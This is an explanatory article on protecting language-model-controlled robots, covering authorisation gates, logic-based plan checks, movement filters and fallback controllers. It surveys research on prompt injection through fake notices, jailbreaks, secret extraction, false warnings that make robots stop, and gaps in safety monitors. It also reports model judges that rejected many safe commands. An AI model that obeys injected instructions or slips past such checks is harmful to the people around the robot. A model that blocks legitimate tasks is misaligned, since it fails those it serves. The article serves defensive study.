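| Content of a notice or announcement | Camera or microphone, as an observation only |
| Next action | Language model, as a proposal only |

Between the model and the motors is an authorisation gate, a small program that compares each proposed action with the mission. Chepuri and Srivastava write its decision as

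Auth(M, a, s, t) = C₁ ∧ C₂ ∧ … ∧ C_m

where M is the mission, a is the action, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, t is the time, and each C is a check that the action either passes or fails. The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single failed check is enough to reject the action. When the robot reads the notice about Station 103, the following happens:

1. The model treats the notice as an update and proposes driving to Station 103.
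2. Ordinary code converts the proposal into fixed fields and labels the new destination as coming from the camera. It doesn't rely on the model's own account of the source.
3. The gate checks the signature, the expiry time and the robot's identity, which are all in order.
4. The gate compares the destination with the mission. The operator signed for Station 101, so the gate rejects the action and logs the reason.
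5. A separate safety gate, which checks for physical danger, would have approved the route. The motors need approval from both gates, so the robot doesn't go.
6. The robot stops and asks the operator, or waits for a newly signed mission.

The comparison in step 4 would stop this trip even without labels. Labels matter more when the mission contains a condition. Suppose the operator lets the robot return to base if its battery is low. With labels, only a reading from the battery sensor can trigger the return, not a notice with the words "battery low".

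This design also works when no text filter could tell the ward manager's genuine notice from the thief's exact copy, because the gate treats neither as an order. If the manager wants deliveries to go to Station 103, someone authorized to redirect them has to sign a new mission, and the thief has no signing key.

### 109 wrong plans

In a preliminary test, Chepuri and Srivastava tried to divert two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Qwen2.5 7B, from their signed missions. They used six kinds of attack, such as changing the destination, the object or a numerical limit. The planners followed the injected deviation in 109 of 240 trials, and the gate refused all 109. Claude Haiku 4.5 deviated in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120, so a hospital that relied on the model alone would be much less protected with Qwen2.5 7B.

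The perfect score is weaker statistical evidence than 109 independent trials would be, because the gate is an ordinary program that gives the same answer to the same input, and many of the 109 plans repeated similar deviations. The test mainly shows that the code does what its designers intended. In a separate test, the gate accepted all seven legitimate actions it received, but seven is too few to show that it rarely refuses legitimate actions.

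In an early trial run, the mission should have let the robot return to base only when its battery was low, but nobody had included that condition, so the gate allowed an unjustified return. After the researchers added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. A hospital would have to write missions for hundreds of routine jobs, and would probably discover some omissions only after something had gone wrong.

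Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that the gate never accepts an action outside a validly signed mission, except with negligible probability. The proof assumes that attackers can't forge signatures or steal keys, that the gate's code is correct, and that no command can reach the motors by another route. It also assumes that the fixed fields accurately describe what the robot will physically do, and that its positioning system is accurate. If the system reports Station 101 while the robot is at Station 103, the gate will approve handing over the package. The gate would also approve a wrong destination if the operator had signed for it.

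The test used symbolic actions, without a simulator or a real robot, and the paper reports no measurements of delay. The test also didn't include a genuine closure of Station 101. Chepuri and Srivastava propose pairing each false notice with an identical change signed by an operator, to check that the gate refuses the first and accepts the second, but they report no results for such a pair. In a real closure, the outcome would depend on how quickly the hospital could notice it, find someone with a key and send a new mission to the waiting robot.

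The gate also can't make a robot act. If a notice causes the model to wait until after 14:30, the robot may do nothing forbidden, but the patient still doesn't get the medicine.

### Asking a person

Some actions are too risky to be covered by one signature at the start of the day. AuthGuard-R gives each action a risk score and requires more approvals as the score rises. Driving along a public corridor needs only the operator's approval. Entering a restricted area may also need a supervisor's approval, and disabling a safety interlock may need approval from several people in a designated group. The mission or a separate signed policy sets these thresholds, so the model can't lower them by describing an action as routine. Each approval covers one action under one version of the mission, so a supervisor's approval to enter one room doesn't allow the robot to enter others.

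People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. The CaMeL researchers list this fatigue among their design's weaknesses, and Willison notes that it affects experts too. Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email in March 2025 while jet-lagged. The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals users click through can create an illusion of oversight, and that reviewing every output becomes impractical when many agents work in parallel. None of these sources gives a rate for how often people approve requests they should refuse, so the evidence here for approval fatigue is experience and anecdote.

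The number of approval requests depends heavily on what triggers them. Suppose a hospital has 20 robots that each make 30 deliveries a day, with ten actions per delivery. Requiring approval for every action would produce 6,000 requests a day, or about one every seven seconds over 12 hours, and nobody could check them properly. If robots needed approval only to depart from their signed missions, and this happened on one delivery in 50, there would be 12 requests a day.

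If the hijacked model writes the approval request, the operator may see a sensible question about a closed station and approve the change. Provenance labels would let the software add that the new destination came from a sheet of paper on a corridor wall, and show the photograph. The operator could then phone Station 101 before deciding.

### Checking claims from other robots

Robots that work in teams also receive claims from each other. A robot may reject a stranger's statement that Station 101 is closed but accept the same statement as a status report from another robot on its team. In *When Coordination Becomes a Threat*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat this as another case of the confused deputy problem, in which a legitimate robot passes on a claim that it has no evidence for. Checking the sender's identity doesn't help, because the sender is a member of the team.

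The proposed Claim Provenance and Verification Gate compares each message with local inspections and other verified records before another robot or the central planner uses it. It classifies the claim as verified, contradicted, unverified or in need of a local check. It passes on verified messages unchanged and adds a warning to the others before passing them on, saying that the claim doesn't prove, for example, that an area is clear or that someone has approved a handover.

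Under attack, the gate reduced the average rate of unsafe violations from 70.0% to 36.6%. The rate fell by 12.5 to 50 percentage points in each of the six combinations of team structure and attacker. But Huang and colleagues tested the gate with only one model, Qwen3-235B, using one task per team structure and three runs of each setup. Violations probably remained common because the gate only adds a warning, which the model can ignore. A gate that withheld unverified claims would be stricter, but it might also withhold a true warning about a spill.

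Bin Khalid and Min (2026), in *Containing Behavioral Cascades from Manipulated Claims in LLM-Powered Multi-Robot Systems*, have a simulated team of warehouse robots investigate a doubtful claim while the team keeps working. If the language model coordinating the robots accepts a false report that an aisle is blocked, and every robot replans at once, even robots that weren't going near the aisle may have to change course to avoid the others. In this method, one robot inspects the aisle from a safe distance, robots that would reach it too soon take a temporary detour, and the rest keep to their routes. The report never changes the trusted map, and the part of the system that assigns these roles doesn't receive the original message.

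Bin Khalid and Min found that this limited the knock-on changes. But every obstacle in their tests was false and the simulated sensors were always right, so the tests don't show how well the method handles a real blockage or a faulty sensor.

An aisle is also easier to inspect than a hospital's decision. A second robot could drive past Station 101 and report that the door was locked, but it might not be able to tell why or where the patients had gone. Even if it confirmed the closure, someone would still have to sign for the new destination.

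## How are a model's commands checked before they are carried out?

A signed mission keeps the hospital robot to its permitted job, but the robot could still spill disinfectant in a ward or swing its arm into a nurse while doing that job. Engineers therefore also check whether commands are safe, usually with software separate from the model. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) draws this lesson from older robotics, where strong guarantees often required separating safety from capability.

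Suppose the hospital robot has an arm, and the operator asks it to take a container of disinfectant to a ward. The model's proposal could go through four checks:

| Check | What it can reject that the check before it cannot | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format and range | Commands the machine can't run, or values outside fixed limits | Driving at 40 metres per second |
| Plan verification | Valid commands that together break a written rule | Carrying an open container into the ward |
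| Second model | Dangers for which nobody wrote a rule | Leaving the disinfectant beside a patient's drinking water |
| Movement check | Movements that are dangerous given where things are now | Lowering the container onto somebody's hand |

Not every system has all four, and some use them in a different order.

### Format and range

A planner usually controls a robot by calling functions. A function called `goto`, for example, might take the name of a destination and report whether the robot got there. Ordinary code can reject a call to a function that doesn't exist, a `goto` call with no destination, or a speed above a fixed limit. It can also check simple preconditions, such as whether the robot is close enough to an object to pick it up.

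These checks are fast, but a command to go to the ward has the correct format whatever the robot is carrying.

### An output filter that leaked nothing

Ordinary code can be very effective when engineers can define exactly what it should block. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks in total. They put three secrets, including a database access ID, in a chatbot's system prompt. An automated attacker tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and learning from the replies.

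Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Instructions never to reveal credentials lasted 49 rounds, and the longest-lasting of these defences, which repeated the security rules at both ends of the prompt, lasted 277. The output filter, code that blocks any reply containing part of the system prompt, prevented all leaks in 15,000 attacks. When the researchers combined all the other defences, 23 of 5,000 attacks still extracted some information, though none of the secrets.

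The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because the filter and the scoring both searched for exact text, so the filter would normally have blocked any reply that the scoring could count as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrased or encoded secret could have escaped both. The number of attacks is also unclear, because the paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000. Several of the researchers work for Swept AI, a company whose testing tools the paper recommends.

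The study still shows that an attacker's instructions can't make a text comparison ignore a match. But running a check outside the model is not enough by itself. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a separate classifier broke after 39 rounds, sooner than any other defence in the long test. It had to recognise the many different ways of asking for a secret, whereas the output filter only had to look for a short, known text.

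A filter can detect a secret by matching its text, but it needs to know an arm's surroundings to judge whether a movement is dangerous. The same command to move the arm 20 centimetres to the left is safe over an empty table and dangerous if a child is standing there. Dangerous positions, like possible requests, are too numerous to list. An arm with six joints, each in one of 100 positions, has a trillion possible poses, and whether a pose is dangerous depends on what is nearby. Ma and colleagues consider a single check before execution insufficient because small differences in position, contact or material can make a safe action hazardous.

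A few physical limits, such as a maximum dose or a top speed, resemble secrets in that they are known values, and a range check can enforce them as reliably as a check can protect a secret.

### A rule written in logic

Rules about combinations of actions need a language that software can test. Many researchers use linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to the usual "and", "or" and "not". G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". The rule "never enter the ward while carrying an open container" could become

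G ¬(in_ward ∧ carrying ∧ open)

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Suppose the model proposes to pick up an open container, go to the ward and put the container down. Software can work out the state after each step and test the rule:

| Step | In the ward? | Carrying it? | Open? | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | No | No | Yes | Met |
| 1. Pick up the container | No | Yes | Yes | Met |
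| 2. Go to the ward | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broken |
| 3. Put the container down | Yes | No | Yes | Met |

The condition has to hold in every state, so the software rejects the plan before the robot moves. Picking up an open container and entering the ward are each allowed, so checking each command separately would miss the problem. If the robot closed the container between steps 1 and 2, the plan would pass.

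The translation into logic can also go wrong. The formula above forbids the robot to open a container that it is holding inside the ward, which the English rule doesn't mention. A more literal version is

G (go_to_ward → ¬(carrying ∧ open))

where → means "implies". This tests the container only when the robot sets off for the ward, so the robot could carry a closed container in and then open it. The hospital might want either version, and the logic can't show which one its staff had in mind.

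### RoboGuard

Writing formulas by hand for every room and object would take too long. RoboGuard, which Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, uses a language model to write them for the scene the robot is in:

1. Before the robot starts work, a designer writes general rules in English. The main tests used three, which told the robot to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.
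2. As the robot explores, mapping software records regions, objects and the paths between them.
3. A second language model reads the rules and the map, reasons step by step and writes LTL constraints. If there is a person in region 5, it might write G ¬goto(region_5). This model never sees the user's commands, so a hostile command can't influence it directly.
4. Ordinary software joins the constraints with "and" and converts them into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them.
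5. The software runs the proposed plan through the automaton, one action at a time. If the plan ends in an accepting state, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, the software replaces it with behaviour that satisfies the constraints.

Ravichandran and colleagues describe the last step as following the proposed plan as far as safety allows, but their simpler published algorithm returns either the whole plan or the safety constraints alone. It therefore mostly replaces a bad plan instead of repairing it, and may discard the plan's useful parts.

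The tests of RoboGuard used jailbreaks with goals such as blocking an emergency exit. They ran each type of attack 210 times in simulated surroundings based on real maps. The strongest of the attacks prepared in advance produced unsafe behaviour in 92.3% of trials without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. An adaptive attacker who could see the map and RoboGuard's internal workings succeeded in 5.2% of trials. On a real wheeled robot, all 35 attacks succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it.

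RoboGuard let the robot do all of the safe tasks. But there were only ten of these in each kind of setting, and they were mostly simple, like finding a computer or counting chairs, so the tests are weak evidence of how often RoboGuard would block more complicated work.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan always satisfies the constraints. The remaining failures therefore come from missing or badly written constraints, for instance when the second model has to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the second model reasoned step by step and 12.8% when it didn't.

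The proof also depends on an accurate map. In one trial, the researchers told the robot to hit a person, but the map was still empty, so RoboGuard had nothing to forbid and let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the collision. If an altered image had kept that person off the map, RoboGuard would not have added the constraint. The words on a hostile sign might also reach the second model if the mapping software copied them into the map, but the tests didn't cover this.

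### Safety Chip and SafeGate

An older system, Safety Chip, has experts check the formulas. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to translate English rules into LTL and to plan household tasks in a simulator. When the planner proposed a forbidden action, the software blocked it and returned the reason so that the planner could try another action.

When experts had checked the formulas, the robot broke no rules and completed 98% of its tasks. When the researchers instead put the rules in the planner's prompt, only 54% to 62% of runs were free of violations. Without the experts, Safety Chip was safe in 84% of runs in one set of tests and 94% in the other, and it completed fewer tasks, because some rules were mistranslated. The simulator reported the exact state of every object, and each task came with an example of the correct sequence of actions. With checked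 formulas, Safety Chip also broke no rules on a real Spot robot, with up to ten rules per task. The researchers again supplied the objects' states and example plans, whereas a robot in a hospital would usually have to work out those states from its own sensors.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which checks a command before any plan is made. A language model lists possible hazards in the command, the surroundings and the available information about the person being served. Fixed rules then determine whether the system authorises the command, rejects it or asks the user for more information.

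An authorised command gets a "contract" with three kinds of condition. Invariants, like the first formula for the ward, must hold at every moment. Guards, like the second, must hold before a particular action. Abort conditions stop the robot. A solver program checks the plan against the contract, and a monitor repeats the checks as the robot works.

SafeGate accepted 77 of 83 safe commands and none of 100 unsafe ones. On the same commands, RoboGuard accepted 62 safe ones and 39 unsafe ones. It also let through 28 of 30 hazardous tasks in a simulator.

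RoboGuard did much worse here than in its own tests because those tests used behaviour that its three rules plainly forbid. In the simulator tasks, the danger came from missing information, a combination of ordinary things, or what might happen after the robot had finished. For example, a command to bring someone a bottle breaks no rule, but it may be dangerous if nobody knows what is in the bottle, and RoboGuard has no way to ask.

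The comparison favours SafeGate because the same researchers created the benchmark and SafeGate's first library of hazards. SafeGate asked for more information on only 28% of the ambiguous commands, compared with 91% for GPT-4o on its own. Its first stage checks the operator's command, so a notice that the robot reads in the corridor would bypass it. The contract would be the only protection left, and it contains only the conditions that seemed relevant when the robot set off.

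### Judgement by a second model

A second model can spot a danger that no rule covers, but it may also block many safe commands. Obi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each as the only judge, and neither accepted any unsafe commands. But GPT-4o accepted only 43 of the 83 safe commands, and Gemini only 10. SafeGate probably did better because it used a model to look for hazards and left the decision to fixed rules.

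The judge also needs to make different mistakes from the planner, because it adds nothing if both miss the same dangers.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a large overlap between the harmful requests that monitors catch and those that chatbots already refuse. Seven monitors screened 647 harmful requests, and each was better at catching those the chatbot refused than those it answered, mainly because the chatbot and the monitors both judged harm partly by how openly a request stated its aim. Adding a second monitor helped little, because most pairs missed the same requests more often than expected by chance. Retraining one monitor on differently worded versions of the same requests raised its detection rate on the answered ones from 24% to 89%, so engineers can reduce the overlap.

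RoboGuard used GPT-4o both to plan and to write the constraints. Hiding the user's command from the copy that writes the constraints stops a hostile command from misleading both, but it doesn't help if neither copy recognises a hazard. In the robot arm experiment described earlier, the verifying model saw the same photograph as the planner, and some printed notes misled both.

Judging is harder still with a VLA, which can't refuse a request because it only produces movements. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, gave a VLA called π0.5 ordinary kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove, along with a harmful or harmless reason for doing them. It completed 97% of the tasks with harmless reasons and 95% to 97% of those with harmful ones.

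Three text guards flagged at least 92% of the instructions that stated the harm bluntly, but at most 6% of those that only implied it. People recognised the harm in 82% of the implied cases, so most of these were not ambiguous. With a lower threshold, most guards could catch more than half of the implied cases, but they would also flag about 10% of harmless instructions. The study covered only five tasks in one simulated kitchen, and every harmful instruction included a reason, which made the harm easier to detect. A plain request to turn on the stove contains nothing for a text guard to detect.

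### Checking each movement

Plan verification needs a plan, and as Liu and colleagues point out, a VLA may not expose one. Engineers can still check the movements that come out. In *VLSA* (2025), Hu, Liu and colleagues present AEGIS, a filter between the VLA and the robot arm. It makes the smallest correction that keeps the arm away from an obstacle:

minimise ‖u − u_VLA‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

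Here u_VLA is the movement the VLA proposed and u is the corrected one. The control barrier function h measures the distance to the obstacle, dh/dt is how fast that distance is changing, and α sets how fast it may shrink.

If α(h) is 2h per second, the arm may approach at up to 20 centimetres per second when it is 10 centimetres from the obstacle, but at only 2 centimetres per second when it is 1 centimetre away. If the VLA proposes an approach speed of 50 centimetres per second at 10 centimetres, the filter reduces it to 20 and leaves any sideways movement unchanged. The permitted speed falls to zero as the distance does, so in theory the arm never touches the obstacle.

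In 1,600 simulated runs, AEGIS improved the rate of obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%. Its mathematical guarantee covers only the end of the arm, not the elbow, and only one obstacle, which a vision-language model picks from a camera image. If that model picks a milk carton when somebody's hand is closer, the guarantee applies to the carton and not the hand. A misleading label might also affect the choice, which would reintroduce the weakness engineers were trying to avoid. The filter also would not stop the arm from handing over the wrong medicine, as long as the arm avoided the obstacle.

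Some safety rules involve exact speeds and times, which ordinary LTL doesn't handle well. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) uses signal temporal logic, which could express a rule that the gripper must stay below 10 centimetres per second for the next five seconds. The method changes the model's probabilities for different movements as little as possible to meet the rule.

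All these calculations can go wrong if the camera image is out of date. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares movement in the image with the robot's joint readings and recent commands. If the arm has moved but the image hasn't changed to match, the image may be delayed or replayed. The monitor tries to recover if it can verify a safe correction, and otherwise starts a limited shutdown procedure. It raised task success by 9.8 percentage points when images arrived late. It might not notice a false sign on a wall, because the sign would move through the image just as a real one would.

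Checks at this stage must be fast. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that a collision may happen while a monitor is still diagnosing the problem. The arm in the AEGIS simulations receives 20 commands a second, so a language model that took one second to judge a movement would finish 20 commands late. The same survey describes a smaller monitor that can raise an alarm in under a tenth of a second, but even that could be up to two commands late. Language models are therefore better suited to judging plans before the robot starts, while simple calculations can keep up with the arm.

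Monitors can check commands without interrupting often. *LabGuard* (2026) converts written laboratory rules into monitors for simulated robots. These monitors intervened at a rate of at most 0.5% and did not reduce task success. However, in most of these tests the safety software logged the violations, so it could have missed some without anyone noticing.

### Safe steps that end badly

A movement check covers only the next moment, and a series of safe movements can still lead somewhere the robot can't safely get out of. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call this a "safe dead end" in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. Their software, VICS-G, leaves the VLA unchanged. When an alarm goes off, it compares several possible actions, scoring each partly on an estimate of whether the robot will still be able to finish the task safely.

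Across six simulated settings, VICS-G reduced the average safety cost, a running penalty for unsafe events, by 1.9% to 57.5%. Task success stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the original VLA's. In one run that the researchers picked as an illustration, a robot had to find an apple. The original VLA failed with a cost of 23, software that considered only immediate safety stopped early with a cost of 3, and VICS-G reached the apple with a cost of 11. A low safety cost can therefore mean that the robot stopped before finishing the task. VICS-G can't help if the alarm doesn't go off, because the robot then carries out the VLA's first choice.

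A task can also stall if the VLA keeps proposing movements that the filter keeps changing. *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calls this "shield collapse" and proposes training the VLA on the corrections. But if the VLA is following a hostile sign, the sign will still be there on the next attempt, so the robot also needs a rule for when to give up.

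Some harm begins only after the robot has finished its task. A robot that leaves a box in front of a fire exit may move smoothly and without collisions throughout, so a movement check would approve every movement. Plan verification could reject the box's final position, but only if someone had written a rule about exits and the map showed that this door was one.

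## What should the machine do when the model cannot be trusted?

When a check rejects a command, the machine still has to do something. The hospital robot can usually stop in the corridor, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Designers have to choose a safe response in advance, build a controller that can carry it out without the model, and decide when the model may take over again.

### Where stopping is safe

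Engineers use three terms for what a machine does after a fault. A fail-safe machine enters a state in which it does no harm, usually by shutting down. A fail-operational machine continues to do its task. Graceful degradation means the machine keeps its most important function and stops performing others.

A robot arm that packs boxes can be fail-safe, because once its brakes lock the joints it is only an obstacle, unless, for example, it is pressing someone's hand against a table. An aircraft in flight has to be fail-operational, so a second computer must take over if the first one fails. A ventilator should degrade gracefully, because shutting down may kill the patient within minutes. If the software that adjusts it to the patient fails, it should deliver breaths at a fixed rate and sound an alarm.

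These terms are less precise than they sound. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reports that publications on automated driving use them widely without defining them. A hospital that buys a "fail-safe" robot should therefore ask what the robot does after a fault, and where. Stopping is harmless in most parts of a corridor, but a robot that stops in front of a fire exit blocks it. The patient at Station 101 also still needs the medicine, so someone else has to bring it.

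### The minimal risk condition

For automated vehicles, engineers call the safe end state a minimal risk condition and the manoeuvre meant to reach it a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Automated vehicles* (2026) sorts the triggers for this manoeuvre into faults, unexpected events, and reaching the edge of the conditions the vehicle was designed for, such as the end of a mapped area. A hijacked model would probably count as an unexpected event, unless the designers had planned for it.

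The remaining risk depends on where the vehicle stops. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually not considered safe because other traffic approaches so fast, though it is less dangerous on a slower road. There is therefore a strong reason to move a vehicle that has stopped in a motorway lane, either to the shoulder or back into traffic. But a faulty vehicle might swerve into the left lane and stop somewhere more dangerous.

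Braking to a halt is not automatically a minimal risk manoeuvre. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) reserves the term for manoeuvres that take the surroundings into account, and warns that even these may leave an unacceptable risk. A vehicle needs its perception software to find the shoulder, but after an attack that software may be giving false results. The fallback therefore needs its own way to perceive the surroundings, preferably through sensors that the attack can't reach.

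### A fallback that never reads the notice

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the pilot to recover. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

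Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted mechanism monitors an unverified controller and overrides it when necessary. In the F-16 that controller was a person, but it could also be a language model, because the mechanism doesn't depend on how the controller works.

The Simplex architecture is a common form of runtime assurance. In the hospital robot, it might repeat these steps ten times a second:

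1. The model, which may have been hijacked, proposes a command, such as driving on at 1.5 metres per second.
2. A monitor reads the robot's speed from its wheels and the distance to the nearest obstacle from a laser scanner. It predicts what would happen if the robot obeyed the command for another tenth of a second and then braked.
3. A switching rule passes the command to the motors if the robot could still stop in time. Otherwise, it hands control to the fallback controller.
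4. The fallback controller brakes or steers to a known stopping place. It is simple enough for engineers to verify and uses only the trusted sensors. It never receives the text from the camera, the transcript from the microphone or the model's explanation of its plan.
5. The fallback controller stays in charge until a separate rule returns control to the model.

The notice about Station 103 can change the proposal in step 1, but its text cannot reach the fallback controller. The monitor only has to work out whether the fallback could still bring the robot to a safe stop, which is much easier than recognising an attack.

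The Simplex design suits companies that rent a model and can't inspect it. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex that works with controllers whose internals are unavailable. Hobbs and colleagues add that checking the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the check when the controller changes, which is useful when developers replace their models every few months.

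In their research agenda, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a Simplex layer for vehicles, drones and robots that use large models. They also want each component to report "unknown" or "degraded" when it can't rely on its reading, so that later components don't treat a guess as a fact. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) is more doubtful and calls it an open question how to adapt such methods to language models, whose failures come from faulty reasoning instead of broken hardware.

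A robot needs the same distance to stop whether its model is broken, confused or hijacked, so the cause of the failure hardly matters for collisions. A monitor can calculate that distance, but other failures, such as delivering medicine to the wrong ward, have no simple physical measure. The robot still needs an authorisation gate for those.

The fallback also needs a safe state to put the machine in. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a ground vehicle can stop, whereas a fixed-wing aircraft may need a circle it can fly safely until someone decides what to do next. Separate software doesn't guarantee an independent fallback. If the model and the fallback share a battery, motor driver or laser scanner, one fault can disable both.

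### Keeping enough room to brake

Near the limit, a system that switches between two controllers may flip back and forth many times a second, which wears out the motors and jolts any passengers. A control barrier function, like the one in the AEGIS filter for robot arms, allows a gentler correction.

In AEGIS, h was simply the distance to the obstacle. A heavy delivery robot can't change its speed at once, so its filter must also allow for the distance it needs to brake:

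h = d − v²/(2a) − m

Here d is the distance to the obstacle ahead, v is the robot's speed, a is the deceleration it can rely on and m is a safety margin. The term v²/(2a) is the braking distance, so h is the distance the robot has to spare. Hobbs and colleagues use an equivalent formula, without the margin, for a car driving towards a wall. If the car is two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, h is far below zero and a crash is inevitable, even though it hasn't happened yet.

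The filter allows a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −k·h

where dh/dt is the rate at which the spare room changes and k is a positive constant. As in AEGIS, the limit tightens as the room runs out. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−kt) after t seconds, so it can approach zero but never fall below it.

When the robot brakes at a rate b, the formula gives dh/dt = −v + v·b/a. Putting this into the condition shows that b must be at least a(1 − k·h/v). Suppose the robot is moving at 1.5 m/s, a is 1 m/s², m is 0.375 metres and k is 1 per second. The braking distance is 1.125 metres, and the filter requires the following:

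| Distance to the obstacle | Room to spare (h) | Least braking the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.5 m | None |
| 2.25 m | 0.75 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| 1.5 m | 0 m | 1 m/s² |

Braking at the full rate a makes dh/dt zero, which satisfies the condition whenever h is zero or more, so the robot always has at least one permitted command. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) makes this the essential part of its definition, requiring that some available command satisfy the condition in every state. The paper proves that a controller which always obeys the condition, and whose commands vary smoothly enough, keeps h at zero or more if it starts there. Whatever command a hijacked model outputs, the robot should stop at least 0.375 metres from the obstacle.

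That guarantee holds only if the sensors measure distance and speed correctly, the brakes deliver 1 m/s² even on a wet floor, the filter runs often enough, and the obstacle stays still. The robot takes 1.5 seconds to stop, and in that time a person walking towards it at 1 m/s covers 1.5 metres, four times the margin.

Ames and colleagues add that the same condition pushes a system back into the safe region if a small error takes it outside. In this example that would require braking harder than a, so engineers should set a below the brakes' actual limit.

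Engineers can also allow for measurement error, for instance by subtracting the largest plausible error from d. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes a more elaborate filter that accounts for uncertainty about the machine's state to defend against adversarial attacks. In *Not an Accident*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found that such filters' guarantees hold only when their settings suit the task and surroundings, and that hostile goals could lead to collisions in simulation and on a real humanoid robot.

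### How fast does a check have to be?

So far the calculation has assumed that the robot reacts immediately. If a check takes t seconds and the robot keeps moving in the meantime, it travels v·t before it starts to brake. Its total stopping distance is then v·t + v²/(2a). For the same robot, without the margin:

| Time for the check | Distance during the check | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
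| 0.2 seconds | 0.3 m | 1.125 m | 1.4 m |
| 2 seconds | 3.0 m | 1.125 m | 4.1 m |

If a door opens two metres ahead, the robot with the 0.2-second check stops in time, while the one with the two-second check hits the door. To stop within two metres, a robot with a two-second check could go no faster than 0.83 m/s, compared with 1.8 m/s for a robot with a 0.2-second check.

The fast loop, which approves each movement, can therefore run only checks that reliably finish in a small fraction of a second. These include limits on speed and force, distance calculations, barrier functions and a comparison with the signed mission. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes barrier functions as fast to compute.

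A large model that takes two seconds to respond belongs outside this loop. It can judge the plan in advance and examine the next stretch of corridor while the robot drives along one the model has already approved. The fast checks handle anything that appears in the meantime.

Engineers have to plan for the slowest response. A check that usually takes 0.2 seconds but occasionally takes two, perhaps because the hospital's network is busy, still requires 4.1 metres. A simple remedy is to set a deadline, after which the software treats a missing answer as a refusal, although this lets anyone who can slow down the network stop the robot.

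### Stopping as the attacker's goal

If any doubt makes the robot stop, an attacker can stop it by creating doubt. In a semantic denial-of-service attack, the attacker feeds a machine false but plausible warnings so that it keeps stopping or refusing. The attacker doesn't need the robot to do anything its developer forbade, because the robot is supposed to stop after a warning.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested four vision-language models with short false warnings in the transcript from a simulated home robot's microphone. They compared seven system prompts. One treated the audio as trustworthy, and another told the model to treat all audio as unreliable. They counted complete stops, and also any disruption, which included calling a person unnecessarily or merely acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the task. With the five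 most effective warnings, they found:

| Model | Stopped, audio trusted | Stopped, audio distrusted | Any disruption, audio trusted | Any disruption, audio distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% | 5% | 77% | 5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70% | 2% | 70% | 27% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 45% | 30% | 45% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 84% | 10% | 96% | 98% |

When prompted to distrust the audio, Qwen mostly acknowledged the warnings without continuing its task. The prompt itself caused much of this disruption, since about two thirds of Qwen's responses under it were disruptive even without an attack. Counting only complete stops would miss this disruption and make the prompt appear to work well on Qwen.

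Gemini's 5% looks much better, but the prompt to distrust the audio protected the robots from false warnings largely by making them ignore real ones. With that prompt, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards.

The weakness doesn't seem to come mainly from safety training. Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen without the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, and it stopped in 14.5% of cases, compared with 13.8% for the original.

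These results cover only the models' decisions, because the scenes were computer-generated pictures and no motors were involved. Steinberg and Gal concede that someone close enough to play a false warning could often unplug the robot or stand in its way. The attack therefore adds little to what that person could already do to a single robot. It matters more if a whole fleet uses one speech-recognition service, because an attacker who compromised that service could stop every robot at once.

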